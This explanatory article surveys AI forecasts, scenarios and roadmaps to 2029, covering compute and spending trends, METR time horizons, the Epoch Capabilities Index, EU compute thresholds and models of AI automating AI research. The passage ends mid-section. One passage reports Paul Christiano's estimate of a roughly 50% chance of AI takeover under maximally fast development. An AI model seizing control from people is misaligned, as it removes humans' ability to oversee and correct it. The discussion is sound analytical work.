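# What AI forecasts and roadmaps predict for capability and regulation by 2029

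## What counts as an AI forecast, scenario or roadmap

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence systems will reach particular levels of ability, and how that will affect research, work and government. Survey researchers ask academics and professional forecasters for estimates, small research groups build mathematical models, AI companies announce dates for their own projects, and legislatures write dates into law. Many of these dates fall between 2027 and 2030. They are hard to compare because a company's goal and an expert's estimate are different kinds of claim, even if both name the same year. People who use the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) may also mean very different systems.

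Views also moved sharply in November 2026, when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Some forecasters brought their dates forward by years, while others thought the reaction was overdone. Readers need to know whether each date comes from a forecast, a scenario or a roadmap to follow that argument.

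### Five kinds of statement

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a date and a probability. After reading METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI that can take over AI research from the best human researchers "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", provided nobody deliberately slows development down. If 2027 passes with no slowdown and no such system, that will count against the forecast but not disprove it, since they said only that the arrival was likely.

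A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI overtaking people at every task during 2027, and calls this "one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy, but each added detail, such as a nationalised Chinese research effort or a particular datacentre, makes the whole story less probable. Their own middle estimates were also later than 2027, so readers who took the title for a confident forecast were wrong about both the date and the level of confidence.

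In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target date for an automated AI researcher. A target is something an organisation is trying to achieve, and a company can reasonably set one it will probably miss, since an ambitious date helps with budgets and recruiting. OpenAI did not say how likely it was to meet the date, so the target is not a forecast.

A recommendation written as a story is easy to mistake for a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, later wrote *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without that intervention, so anyone who quotes the title as the group's expected date is giving a date ten years too late.

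A legal deadline sets the date a rule starts to apply, and legislators can change it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Anyone who had used the earlier dates to predict when companies would face those duties would have been wrong. A deadline is also not an estimate of how many companies will comply.

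A roadmap is a dated sequence of steps that can mix all of these. It may list what the author expects alongside what the author wants, so each line needs to be read separately.

### The most likely date and the middle date

Forecasters seldom believe in a single year. They spread probability over many years, and then somebody asks them for one number. Two common choices are the mode, the single most likely year, and the median, the date with half the probability before it. Here is an invented distribution for some AI milestone:

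| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| 2033–2040 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2028, the year with the largest share of the probability. The median is about the middle of 2030, when the running total crosses 50%. The median is later than the mode because the milestone could come long after 2028 but only a little before it. Although 2028 is the most likely year, this forecaster gives an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive then. An average date can't be calculated because the forecast includes some chance that the milestone never arrives.

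Several newspapers have mistaken the difference between a mode and a median for a change of mind. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' modal year was 2027. The group released a new model at the end of 2025, and the newspapers compared its median-based output with that earlier mode. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post among them. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035, but the newspapers measured the shift between two different statistics. In some cases they also compared two different people's forecasts, because the model's website showed Lifland's settings by default and the newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo.

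Scenarios have a related weakness. A chain of individually sensible guesses comes out too fast, because steps can overrun by more than they can finish early. Suppose a story needs three steps in a row, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. An author who picks the most likely length for each step writes a three-year story, but there is only a 22% chance that all three steps take one year (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The most likely total is five years, which is also the median.

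### Forecasts with a condition attached

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true. The most common assumption in this field is that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that all its forecasts would from then on assume development "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier supplementary material had implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but in practice some authors had assumed there would be none. Its older dates are therefore somewhat ambiguous and may not be directly comparable with later ones.

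A forecast that assumes no substantial slowdown can differ greatly from a forecast of what will actually happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if there is no substantial slowdown. She also sees a 30% chance of such a slowdown, in which case she would give the milestone only 10%. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so she thinks the milestone is more likely than not without a slowdown but less likely than not overall. If the slowdown comes, nobody can score the 60% forecast, because its condition wasn't met. A vague condition therefore lets a forecaster whose prediction fails claim that it never applied, since people could disagree over whether a two-month pause at one company counts as "substantial".

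Estimates of danger are conditional too. In the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Rob Wiblin reports that Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano hopes the world will do better than that, but he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high under realistic policies. Quoting the 50% without its condition would misstate his claim.

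### The shared measures

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *AI 2027* gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly seventy times as much. Effective compute adjusts the total for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. If new algorithms need only a tenth of the computation for the same result, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP with the old ones. The adjustment depends on what counts as "the same result", and the AI Futures Project now thinks the idea that a single quantity of compute determines ability is "increasingly fraught".

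Partly for that reason, the group switched its main display to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from an AI model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161, rising by 15 points a year. In the project's own model, each tenfold increase in effective compute is worth a fixed number of points, so the difference between two scores is meaningful, but a system that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

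METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, even if the system itself needs only ten minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, often much shorter, so any quoted horizon should include the percentage.

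How well the measure applies to real jobs is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests that a machine must mark as pass or fail favour tidy tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show shorter horizons on messier work. A system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so by this definition the trend must eventually depart from any ordinary exponential curve. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to fully automated coding.

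Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work. *AI 2027* explains an uplift of 1.5 in algorithmic research as making a week and a half's progress in one week. Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by less. In a hypothetical research project that spends half its time on people thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments to run, making the people 1.7 times faster makes the project only about 1.26 times faster. For the whole project to go 1.7 times faster, the people would have to work nearly six times faster. This example shows why Lifland and colleagues treat 1.7x faster AI progress, the figure they derive from METR's report, as much more significant than employees who are 1.7 times as productive.

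### The milestones, and the trouble with "AGI"

The AI Futures Project uses an ordered series of named milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the lowest, the Automated Coder, as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The stricter tests in the table come from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and all of them are based on what would happen if the future system were dropped into the present day.

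| Milestone | Working test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone matches the output of its human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Meets the AC test, and has judgement about research as good as a staff made up entirely of people at the level of the company's best researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
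| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

AC and SAR concern work inside an AI company, while TED-AI concerns office work generally. One of the main disputes is whether a SAR leads quickly to a TED-AI. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects it to, because a company can set its SAR to building better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with later dates usually expect a bottleneck at this step, such as collecting data from fields outside AI research, and that METR's report has no bearing on that bottleneck. This seems right, at least about the report, because evidence of faster AI research is evidence about SAR, and applying it to TED-AI requires a further assumption.

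Even careful writers use these terms inconsistently. Zvi counts a SAR as "superintelligence", and Tadepalli uses the word for TED-AI, while the AI Futures Project reserves it for something well beyond TED-AI. The group has mostly stopped using "AGI" in precise forecasts, yet its history of Kokotajlo's AGI dates lists 2030 as his November 2020 forecast, based on a remark about a "point of no return", which concerns human control rather than machine capability.

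Differences in definition can put forecasts decades apart even when the forecasters agree about the technology. For example, two people might both expect AI to match top experts at all desk work in 2031 and robots to manage every physical job in 2055. If one uses "AGI" to mean desk work and the other uses it to mean every job, their AGI dates will differ by 24 years. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, found a similar but larger gap. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Definitions can't fully explain that gap, since a machine better at every task ought to be able to do every occupation, so the wording of the questions evidently affected the answers too.

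Other forecasts differ even when their definitions are comparable. According to Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for its expert panel as AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The panel's median arrival year was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI, which is hardly an easier standard, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel answered before METR's November report, which may explain some of the gap, but most of it looks like real disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

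### What makes a forecast gradable

A reader can grade a forecast only if it has a date, something to measure, and a resolution rule that sets in advance who decides the outcome and on what evidence. "AI will transform programming by 2028" has only the date. This forecast has all three: "By 31 December 2028 METR will have published a 50% time horizon above 170 hours for a model on public sale; if METR has stopped publishing, the question is void."

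Lee's example of a failure is the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027", which it does not define. The omission is odd because Benaich grades his own predictions and requires any with several conditions to meet all of them. He counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among his previous ten.

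An outsider can turn loose statements into a testable forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this with Anthropic's statements about powerful AI, and gave the resulting forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. The post also asks for intermediate predictions, which let readers judge a forecaster before the final date. A precise measure can still be a poor one. *AI 2027* used a particular survey to measure its prediction about public attention to AI. The survey showed no rise by August 2026, so the forecasters had to record the prediction as their biggest error, even though they thought attention had plainly grown.

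Readers can check a forecaster's calibration over many gradable forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages. The Brier score also rates each individual forecast. It is the squared difference between the probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all the questions. A score of 0 is perfect, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

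Suppose a forecaster gives four events chances of 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. Her squared errors are 0.04, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.125. A second forecaster who answered 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% would get three of the four exactly right, but his one mistake has a squared error of 1, so his average is 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time. A third who answered 25% for all four would be perfectly calibrated, since one in four happened, but would average 0.1875, worse than the first forecaster, because he didn't distinguish between the events.

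This kind of scoring works poorly for big milestones, because each happens at most once. It has to rely on smaller questions along the way, and the AI Futures Project may have done badly on one of them. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive of the project's model-based distributions gave a less than 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the forecast's squared error on that question is above 0.92.

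## Projections from trends in computing power, spending and test results

Trend extrapolation assumes a quantity that has grown at a steady rate for years will keep growing at that rate. It is the simplest way to forecast AI, and several more elaborate models use its results as inputs. The forecaster chooses a measure, fits a growth rate to its past values, looks for limits that could break the trend, and then projects the trend forward.

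Percentage scores on a single test are a poor basis for projecting trends. They can't pass 100%, whereas computing power, spending and task length have no fixed upper limit. In addition, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has yet built tests hard enough to challenge the AI systems of later years.

A quantity that starts at A and grows by a constant factor g each year reaches A × gᵗ after t years and doubles every ln 2 / ln g years. Fourfold annual growth means doubling every six months. Small errors in g compound. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies the starting amount by 1,024 and growth of 5x by 3,125, so two reasonable readings of the same data can produce projections that differ by a factor of about three.

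### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, is a detailed public example. Google DeepMind, which commissioned it, spends heavily on AI and benefits if people believe the spending will pay off, but Epoch gives enough of its data and reasoning for others to check. Its central assumption is that computing power drives progress, and that new algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use more computing power. Epoch notes that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well.

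| Input | Growth rate Epoch used | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | 4–5x a year | About 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times the 2025 level |
| Hardware for the largest training cluster | 1.9x a year | $100–200 billion |
| Training data | 2.7x a year | Continued growth, with more images, video and machine-generated text |
| Installed AI chip capacity | 2.3x a year | About 64 times the 2025 level |
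| Power for the largest training run | 2.1x a year | Several gigawatts, perhaps 10 |

The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do 10²⁹ operations. Epoch finds no decisive obstacle to growth in computing power on this scale before 2030.

A common worry is that scaling has "hit a wall". This could mean that the formulas relating training compute to a model's skill at predicting text might stop working, but Epoch sees little public evidence of that. It could also mean that models might get better at predicting text without getting better at useful tasks. As evidence against this, Epoch cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on a test of PhD-level science questions. This roughly matched the trend on that test, a gain of 14% for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch accepts that each further step in scaling is getting harder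 to finance and supply.

Data could also run out. People have published between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (word fragments) of text, and AI companies could use all of it before 2030. Images, audio and video might increase the supply tenfold. Companies can also generate data by having a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then training it on the successful attempts. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to turn tens of millions of tokens of human-written text into trillions of generated tokens. The method works best in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so it may not help much with tasks that need judgement.

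Epoch thinks the compute used for training and for inference, which means running finished models for customers, will grow together, while some people expect companies to shift their chips from training to inference. Epoch's reason is that each can substitute for the other. With ten times more training compute, a model can produce output of the same quality with roughly a tenth of the inference compute. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could therefore use 10 on each and cut its total from 101 to 20.

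Power looks harder to secure, and Epoch AI concedes that training runs needing more than a few gigawatts may be impossible to organise by 2030. Solar panels with batteries, off-grid gas and training across several sites would help. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a shorter version of the study, says that electricity is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that the problem looks solvable after that.

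Investment is the largest uncertainty. Leading AI companies' revenues were growing about 3x a year. If that continued, they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify the projected clusters. But if progress disappoints investors, they can stop funding the clusters long before growth reaches any physical limit.

Epoch's own figures also suggest that chip supply could limit training runs. In 2025 the largest runs each used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while under way. If those runs grow 1,000-fold by 2030 while capacity grows 64-fold, and they still last about as long, one run will need around 39% of all capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025 for all their work. One company could conceivably control 39%, but several competitors could not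 each do so. Limiting the largest run to 10% of capacity would make it about a quarter of the projected size, a delay of only a year on the old trend. After that, training runs could grow no faster than the chip supply.

### Chips, money and power in late 2026

Figures from 2026 mostly support the chip projection. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. That is slightly faster than the 2.3x a year it had projected for installed capacity. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, installed capacity will eventually grow at about the same rate.

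In January, Epoch estimated a faster rate of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x, as summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). That estimate covered growth since 2022, including the 2023 boom, when quarterly additions grew about 6x. The lower October figure therefore doesn't show that growth slowed during 2026. Epoch found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

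The largest data centres have grown faster than total sales. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. This is still slower than the 4–5x a year in the training projection, so companies would have to make up the difference by training for longer or across several sites.

Spending may reach a limit before chips do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, or growth of about 4x a year. If that continued to the end of 2029, Anthropic alone would be spending nearly $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the current American economy. Growth at that rate has to end, but it could last another year or two.

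The large cloud companies are also running short of cash to reinvest. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. They could do so for years if lenders expect AI to be profitable, but the trend would then depend on lenders' expectations as well as the companies' own.

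Electricity use is rising quickly too. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and by July Epoch wrote of "tens of gigawatts". *AI in 2030* projected that AI would use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030, or 2.4% on a faster trend. The lower figure equals a constant draw of about 36 gigawatts, so AI may reach it well before 2030.

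### How many models will exceed legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for models that pose "systemic risks" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above such thresholds. It first estimates the largest training run of each year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the compute used for smaller models, relative to the largest, will be distributed roughly as it has been since 2010, and counts the models above the threshold.

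xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's line. Epoch's middle projection has about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In its conservative scenario, where spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, there are still 61 by 2030. Its aggressive scenario, with a trillion-dollar cluster, has 528.

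Although any one of these numbers is less certain than the overall conclusion, an office set up to examine a handful of models will face at least dozens, because models keep accumulating above a fixed threshold even if the largest models stop growing. The true number could be higher, because Epoch counts only notable models and counts each new training run once. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, but a law might treat them as two. Raising the threshold each year would keep the number manageable, but it would exempt new models as capable as those the law once covered.

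### What Epoch expected AI to do

Epoch predicts AI abilities from compute using a pattern in test results, where more compute usually brings further improvement once AI systems start to improve on a test. The method can't predict anything about tasks where AI has made no progress, so Epoch presents its results as a minimum and declines to give a date for AI that can do any cognitive task.

Epoch expected AI systems to fix software problems, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming tasks by 2030. AI systems could do most of this by November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a prototype that starts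 up on a laptop. This is one demonstration, described by the company that sells the model, but the task went well beyond fixing known problems. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 also scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work done by AI agents.

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than Epoch projected. Epoch thought AI might solve FrontierMath, a set of problems up to expert level, "as early as 2027". In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier. OpenAI also credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. Epoch's view that AI could plausibly prove substantial results on its own before 2030 now looks cautious.

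In biology, Epoch expected AI to answer complex questions about laboratory procedures by 2030 and to predict how small molecules bind to proteins within a few years. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted (capsids are protein shells that can carry gene therapies). This is a related skill, but not one of the tests Epoch extrapolated. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, almost as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Epoch expected that few if any of the drugs on sale by 2030 would have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, because clinical trials last for years.

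In 2025, AI weather forecasts were already better than traditional ones from hours to weeks ahead. Epoch expected further gains, such as more reliable probabilities and better warnings of rare events. These gains depend partly on funding and access to sensor data, and will come gradually.

Epoch expected a more modest effect on people's work, with AI assistants raising productivity by at least 10–20% on desk-based research tasks. Six of the seven studies of programmers it reviewed found gains of 20–70%, but the seventh, arguably the most careful, found that AI slowed programmers down by 20%.

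### Time horizons, and why they fail above 16 hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a range of software and reasoning tasks, then recording how often AI systems succeed at the same tasks. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but rarely on tasks that took more than about four hours.

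METR then fits a curve to these results. In one form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The fit works well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours and β is 1. If a model passes nine out of ten of them, its estimated horizon is 144 hours. If it passes eight, the estimate is 64 hours, so one fewer pass cuts it by more than half. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set, and it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours.

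METR has since tried to extend the range in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has to estimate these times because few experts will spend months on a timed test problem, but any errors in the estimates carry over into the horizon.

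Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. This is a good starting point for a projection because it is the last horizon safely inside the old range. The end of 2029 is about 1,420 days after that release, so with a doubling time of D days, the projected horizon is 12 × 2^(1,420/D) hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time, D, at 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts it at roughly four months, or 122 days. The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

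| Doubling time | Doublings by end of 2029 | Projected horizon | In working years | Horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7.2 | 1,800 hours | 0.9 | January 2030 |
| 122 days | 11.6 | 38,000 hours | 19 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | 16.0 | 760,000 hours | 380 | November 2027 |

All three projections start from the same model, but the longest projected horizon is about 400 times the shortest, almost entirely because their doubling times differ. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 6 hours instead of 12, each date in the last column would be only one doubling time later.

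The three rates give dates that are much closer together than the task lengths. At all three, AI's horizon would reach a working year of human labour between late 2027 and early 2030, which is a usable range for planning. A horizon of 380 years is hard to interpret, since no person has ever spent that long on a task. A large organisation might do as much work in a few months, but it would divide the work among many people, and the test does not measure how well AI would do that.

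### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, which avoids the problem of timing people. Epoch's published values rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places. On 4 November, Epoch changed how it calculates the index, so comparisons between older and newer editions need care.

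If the leading score rises by 14 points a year, it would reach about 213 by the end of 2029. GPT-6 Astra scored 41 points more than GPT-4, and the best model of 2029 would lead Astra by slightly more than that.

A faster rate is possible. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, but he argues that this reading no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR estimates that the rate at Anthropic has doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier moved at double the 14-point rate, it would reach about 260 by the end of 2029.

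Outsiders can't fully check the claim because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The trend that depends on private models is also a weak basis for a five-year projection because it covers only about a year at one company.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to using scores this way. He argues that showing AI is speeding up requires a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If he is right, real progress could be speeding up or slowing down even while scores rise by a steady 14 points a year. The AI Futures Project's model ties points to effective compute, but it doesn't establish how much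 a tenfold increase in compute improves AI in practice. It seems safer to use the index to estimate when AI will pass a particular test than to estimate how much better AI will be in 2029.

### Test scores and real work

Good test results may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that researchers at Berkeley tested AI agents on tasks from 55 occupations, and that every agent scored 0% on the hardest tier.

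METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of their designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit how companies train AI, since automatic checking works for code and mathematics but not for deciding which research is worth doing.

Low scores on realistic work can still rise fast. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks how often AI completes freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best result has risen from 2.5% when the benchmark came out to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, with important gaps. His verdict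 is compatible with Hong's, because a system can do most of the steps in a job at expert level and still produce work that an employer would reject if it fails at one step.

The accuracy of test-based forecasts depends heavily on whether AI's performance on real work lags behind its test results by a fixed amount. If the horizon on messy work is always an eighth of METR's figure, it is three doublings behind, or only a year at four months per doubling. Naam thinks the lag is growing. He reports that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but if the pattern continues, test-based dates for automating real jobs will be wrong by years.

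### Will the pace slow after 2026?

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, also predicts a slowdown because of how companies have used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Horizons had been growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute.

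Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. Two tenfold increases would bring that amount up to the original total. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

Epoch responds to slowdown arguments in general by saying that extrapolation has worked well for a decade and that most reasons for expecting a break in the trend have turned out to be weak. AI help with research could also offset a slowdown, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. The index's growth had not slowed by September 2026, but Ord's prediction is about 2027 and later, so this is not yet evidence against it.

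If horizons double every 122 days until the middle of 2027 and then slow to doubling every 196 days, a model at the end of 2029 would have a horizon of about 5,400 hours, or 2.7 working years. That is around 450 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but a seventh of what it would be if horizons kept doubling every four months.

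## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Some forecasters try to calculate the growth rate, which extrapolation takes as given, because AI systems now do part of the work of developing better ones.

Researchers use computers to test ideas, and the ideas that work produce more capable AI. That AI takes over more of the coding and testing, so the next round of ideas takes less time. But discoveries get harder once people have made the easy ones, and experiments need chips however quickly the code is written. If AI's help grows faster than these obstacles, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips, which forecasters call a software-only singularity. If the help grows more slowly, AI still speeds up research, but the pace stops rising unless companies keep adding computing power. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a looser term for AI that builds better versions of itself.

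### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project released its model of this loop on 31 December 2025, to replace the one behind *AI 2027*. The new model is large, with 33 parameters by Thomas Kwa's count in METR's February 2026 research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

AI takes over coding in the first stage. The model treats coding as a range of tasks from easy to hard, and the share AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. AI that can do 90% of the tasks speeds coding up by only about ten times, however fast it works, because people still have to do the rest. The curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI can eventually do every coding task, at which point the company has its Automated Coder (AC). Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project argues that with a ceiling of exactly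 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which it thinks is unrealistic.

Automated coding makes experiments easier to write, but someone still has to choose which ones to run. That takes research taste, or good judgement about experiments, which AI acquires in the model's second stage. Taste has a large effect because better choices get more out of each chip, so a shortage of chips matters less. In August 2026 all three forecasters estimated that a top researcher's taste is worth roughly four times a median researcher's. They disagreed more about how fast AI's taste improves. On the model's scale, Eli Lifland's middle estimate was 2.3, Brendan Halstead's 2.69 and Daniel Kokotajlo's 3.

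The last stage covers growth from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to superintelligence. Since August the model has simulated training runs, because a company doesn't benefit from a better training method until it has used the method to train a model. This change made very fast growth less likely. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would speed up growth.

Each forecaster runs the model thousands of times with different parameter values and then uses judgement to adjust the results. Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He also set a minimum gap of six months between the AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that the model leaves out.

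### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

No AC exists, so the forecasters have to guess how much effective compute one would need. They do this in three ways and average the results.

The oldest method uses METR's time horizon. The forecaster judges how long a task an AC could complete, then extends the trend to estimate when AI will reach that length. In early 2026, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years. By April he had cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the forecast date for an AC about six months earlier.

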